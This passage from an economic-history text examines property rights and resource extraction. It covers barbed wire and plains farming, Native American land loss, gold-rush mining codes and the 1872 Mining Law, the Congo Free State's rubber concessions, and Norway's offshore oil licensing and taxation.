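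Farmers coped by settling near trees. A family would buy five or ten acres of woodland several miles away and spend the winter splitting fence rails. For every 160-acre farm to have such a plot, about 4% of a county had to be wooded, and many counties had less. In 1874 an Illinois farmer, Joseph Glidden, patented a practical barbed wire. Cheap steel brought the wire's price down from $20 per hundred pounds that year to $4.20 in 1885. By then a homesteader could fence a 160-acre farm for less than $200.

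Hornbeck used the shortage of trees to measure the effects of barbed wire. The wire cost about the same everywhere, so it should have helped most where wooden fences had been most expensive. Using census figures from 1870 to 1920 for counties in six plains states, he compared counties with no woodland to counties with 6% woodland, allowing for other changes in each state.

In the 1870s, treeless and wooded counties developed at much the same pace. Between 1880 and 1900, as farmers switched to barbed wire, the share of farmland that people had cleared, ploughed or otherwise improved rose by 19 percentage points more in the treeless counties than in the wooded ones. After 1900, when all new fences used barbed wire, the difference stopped growing.

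Crop yields also rose by 23% more in the treeless counties during the 1880s. All of that gain came from crops that cattle ruin, such as corn and wheat, and none from hay, which survives trampling fairly well. This is good evidence that the wire worked by keeping animals out, since a general improvement in farming should have helped hay too. Hornbeck estimates the total gain in land values at $103 million, about 0.9% of national income in 1880, with a standard error of $32 million. His evidence that wire also drew more settlers is weaker, because the estimated effect shrinks in some of his checks.

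Changing the law had helped farmers much less than barbed wire did. In 1871 Nebraska made cattle owners liable for damage even to unfenced crops, which should have helped treeless counties most. But those counties fell further behind over the next decade and caught up only after the wire arrived. On the frontier, a farmer with a right to damages still had to find the owner of the cattle and make him pay.

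Cattle companies also shut people out by fencing public land, until Congress banned the practice in 1885. In Texas, small herders who had grazed the open range cut fences at night, and the state made fence-cutting a felony in 1884. In New Mexico around 1890, masked riders called Las Gorras Blancas, the White Caps, tore down fences that newcomers had put across the common pasture of a Mexican land grant. They had much the same grievance as the English villagers at West Haddon.

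### The people already there

Farmers and ranchers were both newcomers to land that Native nations already occupied. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that these nations had a right to occupy their territory but could sell it only to the United States. American law therefore gave prior users some standing, and the government usually took their land by treaty. But the nations had little power to bargain, because their only legal buyer also had an army.

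A treaty also gave little protection once the land became valuable. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, to the Sioux. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, miners rushed in, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation. The Sioux have refused the money, now well over a billion dollars with interest, because they want the land.

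The bison of the Great Plains became a newly viable resource around 1871, when tanners in Europe and the United States learned to turn bison hides into leather for machine belts. Commercial hunters wiped out most of the remaining herds in little more than a decade. Nobody could exclude the hunters, and Native nations that had lived off the bison lost their source of food, clothing and trade. The economists Donn Feir, Rob Gillezeau and Maggie Jones found that people in these nations had been among the tallest in the world and lost that advantage within a generation. Their income per person is still about 25% lower than that of other Native nations.

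Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, tried to measure Indigenous land loss across the contiguous United States. They used treaties, court records and tribes' own archives to map where each nation had lived, then compared those places with the land that governments recognise as tribal today. Native nations once had a documented presence across about 7 million square kilometres. Their recognised land now covers about 427,000 square kilometres, a fall of 94%. Of the tribes in the historical records, 42% have no recognised land. The rest hold, on average, 2.6% of their former area.

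These percentages are rough. The researchers counted a whole county as a tribe's historical territory if the tribe had lived in any part of it, but used exact boundaries for present-day land, which exaggerates the loss. Gaps in the old records make the loss look smaller, as does counting large areas of Oklahoma as tribal land when tribes own only a small part of them. None of these problems is nearly big enough to explain a fall of that size.

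Today's tribal lands lie an average of 239 kilometres from the historical ones, and in one case 2,774 kilometres. Compared with the historical lands, they get about 23% less rain and nearly two more days a year above 100°F (38°C), and are 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. But they are lower and flatter, which suits farming, so the government did not always move people to land that was worse in every way.

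### Allotment after 1887

By the 1880s most Native nations in the West lived on reservations, which they held in common. The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide a reservation into private farms. Each head of a family got 160 acres, each single adult 80 and each child 40. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it and paid no tax on it. Reformers believed that private farms would turn Native people into citizens like their neighbours. Settlers supported the act because they wanted the land left over after the plots were assigned.

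Once everyone had a plot, the government treated the rest of the reservation as "surplus" and bought it for settlers. The Sisseton and Wahpeton people in the Dakotas gave up more than half of their roughly 900,000-acre reservation for $2.50 an acre. At first the government needed a tribe's agreement, but in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could open a reservation without it, much as Parliament could override villagers who refused to enclose.

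The amount of allotted land also shrank. An act of 1906 let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent to manage land. The owner then had to pay property tax and could sell the land. Many sold because they needed cash, or lost the farm for unpaid tax. Tribal land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped allotment. This is the 90-million-acre loss that Farrell and colleagues cite. About two-thirds of it was surplus land, and the rest was land individuals had received and then lost.

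Owners of plots that stayed in trust often died without a will, and each heir took a share of the whole plot. If every owner leaves three heirs, a 160-acre farm has 81 owners after four generations, each with the equivalent of about two acres. They have to agree before anyone can lease or build on it, and they can't easily mortgage it.

Bryan Leonard, Dominic Parker and Terry Anderson reported in 2020 that good farmland has not made reservations richer, as it would be expected to. Officials allotted the better land first, and it became a patchwork of private, trust and tribal plots that is hard to farm or develop as a unit. Christian Dippel, Dustin Frye and Leonard found that allotted plots still in trust are less developed than comparable plots whose owners gained full title.

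Full title made it possible for Native owners to lose their land, and many did, so the second result does not establish that the government should have ended the trusts sooner. A field may be worth more today because a non-Native farmer bought it in 1915, but the family that sold it does not benefit from the increase. Economists also disagree about the effects of trust status. In 2014, Randall Akee and Miriam Jorgensen compared neighbouring tracts and found no sign that it deterred businesses from investing.

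Allotment also seems to have raised Native death rates. In a 2024 working paper, Grant Miller, Jack Shane and Matthew Snipp estimated the increase at between a fifth and a third, depending on the measure.

### Rules the miners made

Gold brought a much faster rush than farmland had. James Marshall found gold at a sawmill in Coloma, California, on 24 January 1848. *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright 2012) cites work estimating that perhaps 3% of American-born men aged 20 to 40 had gone to California by the end of 1850.

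They arrived in a place with no mining law. Colonel Richard Mason, California's military governor, had abolished the Mexican rules in February 1848 without replacing them, apparently before he knew about the gold. The federal government had little interest in collecting a share. It had charged a 10% royalty on lead from the upper Mississippi in the 1820s, but by the 1830s miners and smelters had largely stopped paying, and officials had sold lead-bearing land cheaply, probably for bribes. Enforcing a royalty in California, 3,000 miles away, looked hopeless.

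The miners made their own rules. At first, tools left in a hole showed that somebody was still working it. From 1849, miners met to agree on a written code for each district. A claim in rich ground might be only ten feet square. Clay and Wright collected 52 codes dating from 1850 to 1852 and tallied their provisions.

| Rule | Codes that included it (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Maximum size of a claim | 52 |
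| Limit on the number of claims a person could hold | 47 |
| Requirement to work the claim | 42 |
| Permission to sell or transfer a claim | 36 |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 24 |
| Claims held by companies | 12 |
| Restrictions on foreign miners | 8 |
| Definition of an abandoned claim | 4 |

The economist John Umbeck studied these codes in 1977 and 1981 and treated them as a textbook case of Demsetz's theory. As more people arrived and land became more valuable, miners stopped sharing the ground and divided it into private claims. Umbeck emphasised that they did this peacefully without a government. Nearly every miner had a gun, so each could expect roughly an equal share, and miners stood to lose less by agreeing on claims than by fighting over them.

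Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, objected that the codes gave as much attention to claim-jumpers as to claim-holders. A claim-jumper took over a claim on the ground that its holder had stopped working it. This was legal and, according to Clay and Wright, the most common way to get a claim. Most codes required miners to keep working their claims, but hardly any defined abandonment. Miners kept going to court over questions such as whether a week of illness counted, or a month without water to wash the gravel.

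Claim jumping made sense because most claims were poor. A miner dug long enough to judge his claim, then usually left to look for a better one, so he was as likely to want someone else's claim as to defend his own. Miners' meetings also usually let everyone vote, including men who had no claim, and latecomers would hardly have backed a code that let the first arrivals keep the whole district. In English enclosure, by contrast, Parliament counted votes by the value of land.

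Clay and Wright dispute Umbeck's account, but they agree that the codes kept violence down, and in that sense Umbeck was right to call them orderly. But the codes did not give miners secure property. A farmer who met the homestead rules for five years could then do as he liked with the land, whereas a miner had to keep meeting the rules for as long as he wanted the claim. This extreme diligence rule prevented paper claims but led to constant disputes.

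Few miners got rich. Almost anyone could buy a pan and a shovel, and so many people did that miners' daily earnings fell from about $20 in 1848 to about $5 in 1853, much as the racing model predicts for competitors with equal costs.

### People the rules left out

Mexican and Chilean miners knew more about gold than most of the Americans, and Spanish and Mexican law was largely the source of the rule that a claim lasts only while someone works it. In April 1850 California nonetheless imposed a tax of $20 a month on foreign miners. Thousands left the southern diggings. Merchants who had lost their customers protested, and the state repealed the tax the next year. In 1852 it introduced a lower tax, which it collected mainly from Chinese miners, who had fewer allies.

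In the summer of 1848 Mason estimated that 4,000 people were mining, more than half of them Native Californians. Within two years newcomers had driven out most of the Native miners. In *An American Genocide* (2016), the historian Benjamin Madley estimates that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870. Disease and hunger caused much of the decline, but from reports in newspapers, army records and memoirs, Madley also counted between 9,492 and 16,094 Native people killed by non-Natives from 1846 to 1873.

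California helped pay for the killing by spending about $1.5 million on militia expeditions against Native communities, and Congress later repaid much of it. An 1850 state law let settlers use Native children as unpaid servants. Federal agents had negotiated 18 treaties that would have reserved millions of acres for Native Californians, but the Senate rejected all of them in 1852 at the urging of California's politicians. Some historians dispute the word genocide, though they disagree more about intent than about the number of deaths. Gary Clayton Anderson prefers "ethnic cleansing" because he thinks federal policy aimed to remove Native people rather than exterminate them.

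### From pans to water cannons

The first miners washed gravel in pans. Within two years they were using wooden troughs called sluices, which required several men and a steady stream of water. In 1853 miners near Nevada City, California, began to aim jets of water at whole hillsides and wash them into sluices. A well-known estimate from the period put the cost of processing a cubic yard of gravel at $20 with a pan and 20 cents with a water jet. At the lower cost, gravel that had been too poor to work became viable.

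Hydraulic mining was a cheap method, but it needed expensive equipment to carry water from high in the mountains through reservoirs, ditches and iron pipes. The North Bloomfield company, financed by San Francisco investors, also dug a drainage tunnel nearly 8,000 feet long before it could work its best ground. Individual miners with shovels could not compete. District codes limited how many claims a person could hold, but most let miners sell their claims, and companies bought up the hillsides. Many former claim holders went to work for wages.

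The companies dumped the washed-out gravel in the rivers. The gravel raised the riverbeds, and in winter the rivers flooded farms in the Sacramento Valley and buried them in sand and mud. The town of Marysville built levees and soon had to raise them above the level of its streets. Edwards Woodruff, who owned property there, sued North Bloomfield and other companies. In January 1884 the federal judge Lorenzo Sawyer, who had come to California in the gold rush, barred them from dumping debris in the rivers. They could still use the water jets, but few companies could afford to store the debris, and most large operations closed.

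The miners had been there first, which was enough to win most disputes in the gold districts but did not help them against landowners whose property they were burying. The Nisenan people had lived along the same rivers long before either group, but they could not bring a suit like Woodruff's because they had no title that a court would recognise.

### The Mining Law of 1872

Congress turned the miners' customs into federal law in three acts between 1866 and 1872. Under the Mining Law of 1872, any US citizen, or anyone who intends to become one, can look for minerals on open federal land without asking permission. Whoever finds a valuable deposit can mark out a claim of about 20 acres. The holder originally had to do $100 worth of work on the claim every year. He could also buy the land outright for $2.50 or $5 an acre, depending on the kind of deposit, and either way he owed no royalty under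 the act.

The Mining Law of 1872 still governs gold, silver, copper, lithium and other hard-rock minerals on most federal land, though Congress has changed some of its terms. A 1920 act moved oil, gas and coal to leases with royalties. The 1872 law required claimants to do $100 worth of work on a claim each year, equivalent to more than $2,000 today. Since 1993 most claimants have instead paid a yearly fee, now $200 for a typical claim, so holding an idle claim has become much cheaper.

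In 1994 a subsidiary of the Canadian company Barrick bought Nevada land at the old prices, paying $9,765 for ground that held about $10 billion in gold. A 12.5% royalty, the rate oil companies then paid on federal land, would have brought the public up to $1.25 billion. Congress suspended such sales later that year, but companies can still mine claims without owning the land. Minerals Make Life, a mining-industry website, describes the law as letting miners take billions of dollars' worth of minerals without paying a federal royalty.

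Clay and Wright argue that free access also benefited the country by drawing prospectors from California's gold to Nevada's silver and then to Montana's copper. The government helped them by founding the Geological Survey in 1879, and by the end of the century the United States had the world's leading mining industry. Discovery was rapid under free mining, but their history can't establish that a modest royalty would have prevented this, because the government never managed to collect one in the West.

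The government does not always know who benefits from mining claims. GAO's *Critical Minerals* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, found that the Bureau of Land Management, which handles the claims, rarely checks whether claimants meet the citizenship rule. In a nonrepresentative sample of 15 claimants that appeared to be businesses, auditors found no evidence that seven were incorporated in the United States. Foreign companies can also hold claims legally through an American subsidiary, which does not have to disclose its parent.

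A reform bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) would introduce a royalty, limit sales of land and charge miners a fee to fund the cleanup of abandoned mines. The mining industry instead wanted Congress to reverse a 2022 federal appeals court ruling against the planned Rosemont copper mine in Arizona. The company had planned to put the mine's waste on national forest land where, as News From The States explains, it could not prove that it had a valid mineral claim. The law firm Jeffer says the ruling upended more than forty years of practice. The House voted to reverse it in December 2025, and U.S. Congress' *Mining Regulatory Clarity Act* (2026) reached the Senate calendar in March.

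Senators then added a solution to a much larger bill on permits for all kinds of construction, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. According to Heatmap News' *Miners Struck Gold With the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026), the bill resolved the problem that had troubled the industry since the ruling. Davis reported in *Bill that would help Copper World mine faces key Senate vote* (2026) that the bill would remove a major obstacle to Copper World, the project that replaced Rosemont.

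The Senate passed the permitting bill in November 2026 over tribes' opposition (Scibelli, 2026, *U.S. Senate passes controversial permitting bill that could impact Boundary Waters*). The bill weakens several environmental and historic preservation laws, according to Treisman (2026, *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*). Tribes have relied on such laws to fight mines, including Resolution Copper in Arizona, on land they no longer own. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) announced the signing on 3 December.

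## Rubber and "vacant land" in the Congo Free State

The Congo Free State covered most of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo and was more than 75 times the size of Belgium. From 1885 to 1908 it belonged to King Leopold II of Belgium, who ruled it separately from his kingdom and never visited it. The Free State became notorious for its wild rubber, which villagers gathered under threat of flogging, imprisonment or death.

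Unlike mining gold in the California gold rush, taking anything out of Central Africa required steamers, medicine and soldiers. The technological elite was therefore much smaller and had a much larger lead over the people who already lived there.

### Quinine, steamers and rifles

Historians had usually explained Europe's conquest of Africa by motives such as profit or rivalry between states. In *The Tools of Empire*, Headrick (1981) argued that they had neglected the means. He began with quinine and steamboats. Malaria had kept most Europeans on the coast. In 1841 a British expedition up the Niger lost about a third of its European members, mostly to fever. In 1854 a steamer crew on the same river took quinine every day, and none of them died.

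Rapids blocked the Congo between the coast and Stanley Pool, where Kinshasa now stands, but thousands of miles of navigable water lay above the pool. Porters hauled the steamer *En Avant* past the rapids in pieces, and Gelade (2002) dates steam navigation on the upper river from the steamer's launch in 1882. By 1905 about eighty steamers were working on the Congo and its tributaries.

Headrick's other main tool was the breech-loading rifle. A soldier loaded it from the rear instead of pushing powder and a ball down the barrel, so he could fire several times as fast and reload lying down. *Imperialism and War Technology*, which summarises an earlier article by Headrick, adds that Europeans took care to keep the new weapons from Africans. The Congo's rubber companies withheld them even from some of their own guards. Guards at the trading posts carried breech-loaders, while those in the villages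 had older muzzle-loaders.

These tools explain how Europeans reached the interior better than they explain how Leopold's state gained control of it. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) describes several expanding powers in the region, including slave and ivory traders with links to Zanzibar. Until about 1890 the state mostly worked its way into African trade networks. When it turned to open conquest, it relied on African soldiers and allies, and by 1908 it still had not subdued the whole territory.

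### Why the forest became valuable

Ivory was the Free State's first valuable export. Rubber overtook it after John Boyd Dunlop patented a pneumatic tyre in 1888, as bicycles and then cars pushed up demand. Planters in Asia began to grow rubber trees, but a tree takes about six years to yield. Until the plantations matured, whoever could bring wild rubber out of a forest could earn a large resource rent.

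Most of the Congo's wild rubber came from vines, which anyone could tap with a knife. Leopold's agents were no better at this than the villagers. Collecting rubber took little capital or training, and its main input was labour (Lowes and Montero 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*). The agents' technology helped them reach the forest, ship the rubber and force other people to collect it. Owning the forest would have been worth little to Leopold without power over the people who lived there.

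### From the Berlin Act to a state monopoly

Leopold first claimed the Congo through a private association that he presented as scientific and charitable. Its agents, led by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, collected treaties in which hundreds of chiefs supposedly gave up their sovereignty. Britain, France and Germany accepted the claim partly to avoid conflict with one another, and recognised the association as a state around the time of the Berlin conference of 1884–85, in which no African ruler took part.

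The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* (1885) required a power that took new land on the African coast to notify the other powers and establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and freedom of trade. This test of effective occupation worked like a diligence rule for states, but it required a government to be present while setting few requirements for how it treated the inhabitants. According to Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*, European powers often claimed inland territory without meeting the test, because it covered only the coasts.

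Leopold still had to maintain a presence inland to keep his rights, and doing so cost more than he could easily afford. He tried to raise the money from the forest, partly because the Berlin Act banned import duties, a common source of colonial revenue, until the powers relaxed the ban in 1890.

A decree of 1 July 1885 made all vacant land the property of the state and left local custom to govern the land that Africans occupied. The treaties had implied that the Congo was not terra nullius, since the chiefs must have had sovereignty to sign away, but the decree treated vacant land inside the new state in much the same way as terra nullius. It attracted little criticism at the time. In September 1891 Leopold ordered officials in two northern districts to secure all the ivory they could for the state. Orders over the next few months banned Africans there from hunting elephants or gathering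 rubber unless they handed over what they got. Anyone who bought these goods from them was guilty of receiving stolen property. Leopold maintained that he was only applying the decree of 1885.

In 1892 the state began granting concessions over its new property. The two largest rubber concessions went to Abir (originally the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company) for 30 years and to Anversoise for 50 years. Europeans had not yet mapped the interior, so the contracts defined each area by a river basin. The state took 2% of the profits, but Leopold earned far more from his shares. Lowes and Montero report that he held a majority stake in both companies.

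Leopold also kept a large area, the Crown domain, for himself and published no accounts for it. Félicien Cattier, a professor in Brussels, estimated that it brought in at least 70 million francs in ten years. Leopold spent some of the money on a palace at Laeken and a triumphal arch in Brussels.

### What counted as vacant

In 1904, under pressure from abroad, Leopold appointed three jurists to investigate complaints about the Free State. George Watson Macalpine summarised their findings for the Baptist Missionary Society in *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry into the Administration* (1906). The jurists accepted that vacant land belonged to the state, but found that no law defined "vacant". Officials generally counted land as occupied only if it had a village or crops on it, so the state owned almost everything else.

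Congolese farmers usually cleared a plot, planted it for a few seasons and then left it for years to recover. If a village farmed each plot for two years and rested it for fourteen, only an eighth of its farmland would be under crops at any one time, and an official could treat the rest as vacant. The Free State also treated forests as vacant, though villagers hunted there and gathered fuel, food and building materials. Macalpine, citing a missionary, added that much of this land had definite owners and had passed down through families for generations. Locke had made a similar mistake about hunters' forests in America, but the Free State extended it to farmers' fallow fields.

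According to the commission, strictly applying the rule would let the state prosecute people for theft if they gathered wild produce, and could also stop a village from moving to fresh soil. In practice, officials usually let villagers collect some products, especially palm nuts, but they now did so only by permission.

### The quota system

Company agents listed the men in each village and gave every man a quota, typically about 4 kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight. The village also had to feed the nearest post. As nearby vines ran out, men walked farther to find rubber, and those around Baringa, in Abir's territory, spent about ten days of every fourteen in the forest.

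Leopold's government called this work a tax. The commission accepted the principle, reasoning that people with no property could pay only in labour. But the state had claimed nearly everything they might have sold to pay in money. Macalpine objected that a tax should pay for government, whereas this one enriched companies and the king. The Free State's appeal court had observed in 1899 and 1903 that no law allowed anyone to force Africans to work. The government responded with a decree in November 1903 that legalised forced labour but limited it to 40 hours a month. Assuming eight-hour days, the men around Baringa had been working more than 170 hours a month.

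Armed guards enforced the quotas. The companies recruited them from other regions so that they would be readier to use violence against the villagers. When men fell short, guards flogged them, took their wives hostage or killed them. They also jailed chiefs, including 44 around a single post in July 1902. To prove that they had not wasted ammunition, soldiers had to bring back a human hand for each bullet they fired, and some cut hands from living people. Expeditions burned the houses and crops of villages that resisted.

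Abir and Anversoise nearly exhausted the rubber of the upper Congo by 1905, long before their concessions were due to end. In theory, a long exclusive right should have given the companies reason to conserve the vines, but their agents earned more when they collected more and had little reason to care about later harvests. The companies could also expect plantation rubber to lower the price eventually. Villagers had no share in future harvests, and a man facing a flogging would take rubber from any vine he could find.

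### How many people died

Estimates of the fall in population run from about 1.2 million to 10 million. Nobody counted the population in 1885, and early figures relied partly on Stanley's extrapolations from what he saw on his travels. The highest estimate combines a Belgian commission's 1919 judgment that the population had halved since Stanley's time with a 1924 census that put it at about 10 million. Together they would imply a loss of about 10 million. If the population had fallen by only a tenth, the same census would imply a loss of 1.1 million.

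In more recent work, the demographer Sanderson compared later records of age and sex with standard patterns of births and deaths to reconstruct how the population had changed. This method avoids Stanley's guesses, but it still depends on colonial records and on assumptions about how closely the Congo followed the standard patterns.

A fall in population is also different from the number of people killed, because it includes people who fled and children who were never born. Historians disagree about how much of the decline to blame on the state. Some treat it as largely separate from the atrocities, because sleeping sickness and smallpox killed many people and venereal disease left many women unable to have children. Roes thinks this goes too far, because forced labour, flight and burned fields left people hungry and exhausted, and so more vulnerable to disease. He considers a precise total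 unattainable but has no doubt that the population fell severely, including in districts that produced no rubber.

### Why the Berlin Act did not prevent it

The Berlin Act promised complete freedom of trade in the Congo basin and prohibited monopolies. Leopold argued in his defence that an owner who sells the produce of his own land does not restrict anyone's trade. Once the state owned the forest, Africans could legally sell very little. The commission concluded that in most places, even if trade were free, there would be "nothing to trade with".

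The Act also bound its signatories to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and help suppress slavery, but it gave nobody the power to make Leopold comply. It entrusted supervision to an international commission only where no state was sovereign, and the signatories never set up that commission. Arbitration was optional. The Congolese had no standing to complain under the treaty, and the governments that could complain had little to gain from a quarrel.

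European traders shut out of the rubber business were among the first to protest. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping line, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo but carried back mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber and began to campaign against the regime. Missionaries supplied testimony and photographs.

In 1903 Britain sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to investigate, and published the *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement, on the Administration of the Congo Free State* the next year. Casement described a town that soldiers had fined 55,000 brass rods, worth about £110, for failing to supply chickens. Many people there had sold their wives and children to pay. Morel and others then founded the Congo Reform Association, which publicised the abuses in Britain and the United States.

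Leopold could dismiss Morel and Casement as agents of British merchants, but his own commission confirmed much of what they had reported. Although the commission did not publish the testimony it heard and wanted to keep the labour tax in a milder form, its 1905 report made the Congo a political issue in Belgium. Under continuing foreign pressure, parliament voted in 1908 to take over the colony. Belgium assumed the Free State's debts of 110 million francs and promised Leopold another 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices, but the Congolese received no compensation.

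### What annexation changed

Belgium's parliament now controlled the administration, and between 1908 and 1910 it began replacing the labour tax with money taxes and reopening trade. But Roes finds little evidence that annexation was a turning point in practice. Abir and Anversoise had already left in 1906, partly because rubber was scarce, and forced collection continued in the Kasai and Lomami regions after 1908. Belgian officials later forced farmers to grow cotton and other crops for sale.

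The state also kept its claim to vacant land. In 1911 it gave the British soap maker William Lever the right to acquire up to 750,000 hectares for palm oil, and his company used forced labour too.

### The old concession borders today

Abir and Anversoise operated for only fourteen years, but Lowes and Montero found that people in their former territories are still poorer than their neighbours. They used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people living within 100 kilometres of the old borders on either side, a method called a regression discontinuity design. The borders followed the edges of river basins, and the land on both sides had similar rainfall, soil and disease risks. The available records also show that the societies on both sides were similar before 1892. A sudden difference at the border is therefore likely to come from the concessions.

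| Outcome | Estimated difference just inside the concessions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 1.4 fewer | 0.2 to 2.6 fewer |
| Share of people able to read | 15 percentage points lower | 1 to 29 points lower |
| Household wealth (log scale) | 0.26 lower | 0.01 to 0.51 lower |
| Women's height for age | 9 percentile points lower | 2 to 17 points lower |
| Children's height for age | 9 percentile points lower | 2 to 15 points lower |

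The average person in the sample had about five years of schooling, so a gap of 1.4 years is large. Lowes and Montero put the wealth gap at about 26%, but the exact conversion from the log scale is 23%. The intervals are wide, so the size of each effect is uncertain, but all five estimates point in the same direction. As a check, they ran the same comparison at the edges of the country's other major river basins and mostly found smaller differences. They can't fully rule out that the most capable people moved away, but only very heavy migration of this kind could explain the results.

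The lasting damage may have come partly through village chiefs. Companies had replaced or killed chiefs who resisted and given power to men who would enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the old Anversoise border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and did less to maintain roads and schools. But people whose families came from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had needed to rely on one another.

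These figures measure only the extra harm of living inside a concession. The Free State also took food, labour and soldiers from people outside the concessions, so they probably understate the total harm its rule did to the Congolese.

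## Norway's offshore oil

Norway is the best-known case of a country that relied on foreign companies to extract its oil and still kept most of the resource rent. In the early 1960s it had no oil industry. American and European companies had the drilling rigs, geologists and capital, which made them the technological elite of the North Sea. The Norwegian state saves its oil income in a fund that was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts the fund's value at $2.3 trillion, or about $400,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people.

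### Phillips asks for the whole shelf

In 1958 the Geological Survey of Norway advised the foreign ministry to discount the possibility of oil off the Norwegian coast. A year later, drillers found an enormous gas field at Groningen in the Netherlands, and oil companies began to wonder how far north the same rocks ran. In October 1962 the American company Phillips Petroleum asked Norway for a concession over its territorial waters and any part of the North Sea shelf that was or might become Norwegian. In return, it offered seismic surveys worth $1 million, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *Norway declares sovereignty over continental shelf* (2019). *Norway's petroleum history*, on the Norwegian authorities' oil website Norskpetroleum.no, describes the offer as $160,000 a month.

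Norway did not yet own the offshore resources that Phillips Petroleum wanted. A 1958 convention gave coastal states exclusive rights to the resources of their continental shelf, which it defined as the seabed down to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper wherever anyone could exploit it. In May 1963 Norway proclaimed sovereignty over its shelf, and in June parliament made the resources there state property, so from then on no company could acquire them by being the first to take them.

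The government still had to settle where its shelf ended. In March 1965 Britain agreed to a line halfway between the two coasts, though it could have argued that the Norwegian shelf stopped at the trench, up to about 700 metres deep, that runs along Norway's southern coast. Denmark accepted the same principle that December, according to Oilfield Technology's *Fifty years since it all started*. The timing may have helped Norway, because in 1969 the International Court of Justice held that West Germany did not have to accept a halfway line, and Denmark and the Netherlands later gave up some seabed to West Germany.

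Offshore Norge, the Norwegian oil industry's association, notes that Denmark had meanwhile given a single shipowner, A. P. Møller, an exclusive concession. Norway decided against giving its shelf to one company. It let Phillips conduct surveys in 1963 but did not answer the company's request for exclusive rights. Phillips kept sending reminders until 1986, when an official wrote a formal refusal to the head of its Oslo office, who was a friend of his.

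### Small blocks and early deadlines

Norway divided the shelf into blocks, each covering somewhat more than 500 square kilometres in the North Sea. In April 1965 it offered 278 of them. Oilfield Technology reports that eleven applications covered a total of 81 blocks, and that nine companies received 78. About 200 of the blocks on offer remained with the state.

Those blocks became far more valuable in December 1969, when Phillips reported finding Ekofisk, one of the largest offshore oil fields in the world. The government could now demand more from applicants. In later rounds it offered only a few blocks at a time, starting with the most promising areas, so that it could use the results of earlier wells to set the next terms.

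Norwegian officials awarded licences based on applicants' expertise, finances and plans for the block instead of auctioning them, which gave the state more control but also more room for favouritism. Each licence came with a work obligation, usually a seismic survey and sometimes a set number of wells. Under the first licences, companies also had to return half of their area in stages by the ninth year. Today they have up to ten years to explore, and can normally keep a licence for another 30 years if they have done the promised work.

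These diligence rules made it hard for companies to hold a block without working on it. Norway could limit the early spending they cause by setting obligations for each block and deciding when to open new areas. Companies competed for licences without having to race to reach the seabed first.

### The state becomes an oil company

In 1972 Norway founded a state oil company, Statoil, now called Equinor. The state then took a share of at least 50% in every new licence. The foreign partners usually paid Statoil's share of the exploration costs, so the state risked little money before a discovery. In 1974 Mobil discovered Statfjord, which proved to be Norway's largest oil field. Statoil owned half of the licence, learned the business alongside Mobil and took over running the field in 1987.

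From 1979 the government also favoured applicants that signed technology agreements. In some of these, companies promised to do at least half of the research needed to develop a field in Norway. The agreements lasted until the early 1990s, when Norway prepared to join the European single market. They brought work to Norwegian laboratories, but their net benefit is hard to measure because companies might have done some of the research there anyway, and the state might have obtained more money without the agreements.

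Norway's shipyards, engineers and experienced civil service helped it learn the oil business. It was also lucky that Farouk al-Kasim, an Iraqi geologist who had worked for the main oil company in Iraq, moved to Norway in 1968 to get medical care for his son. The industry ministry hired him, and he helped design both Statoil and the agency that regulates the industry.

By the early 1980s Statoil was handling so much money that politicians worried about its power. In 1985 they transferred part of its licence shares directly to the state, which now pays its portion of a field's costs and receives the same portion of the income. The state sold some of Statoil's shares to private investors in 2001 but kept a majority.

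### One year's profit through the tax

Norway added a special tax on oil profits in 1975, after the price of oil roughly quadrupled, and applied it to fields that companies had already developed. Companies lose bargaining power once they build platforms, because they cannot take them elsewhere. But a state that exploits that weakness too freely will find it harder to attract new investors. Norway has kept the combined rate of corporate tax and special tax at 78% since 1992.

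According to Norskpetroleum.no's *The petroleum tax system*, a company first pays the ordinary company tax of 22%, then a special tax of 71.8% on what remains. On a profit of 100, it pays 22 in ordinary tax, which leaves 78. It then pays 71.8% of that, or 56, in special tax, for a total tax of 78.

A company deducts investment over six years for the ordinary tax and all at once for the special tax. In a hypothetical example, a company sells oil for 1,000 million kroner, spends 200 million on running costs and invests 300 million in new wells.

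| Million kroner | Ordinary tax (22%) | Special tax (71.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil sales | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running costs | −200 | −200 |
| Investment | −50 | −300 |
| Ordinary tax | n/a | −165 |
| Taxable profit | 750 | 335 |
| Tax due | 165 | 241 |

The company pays 406 million of the 500 million it has left after costs. Its remaining deductions then save it about 3 million a year for five years, lowering the total to 390 million, or 78%.

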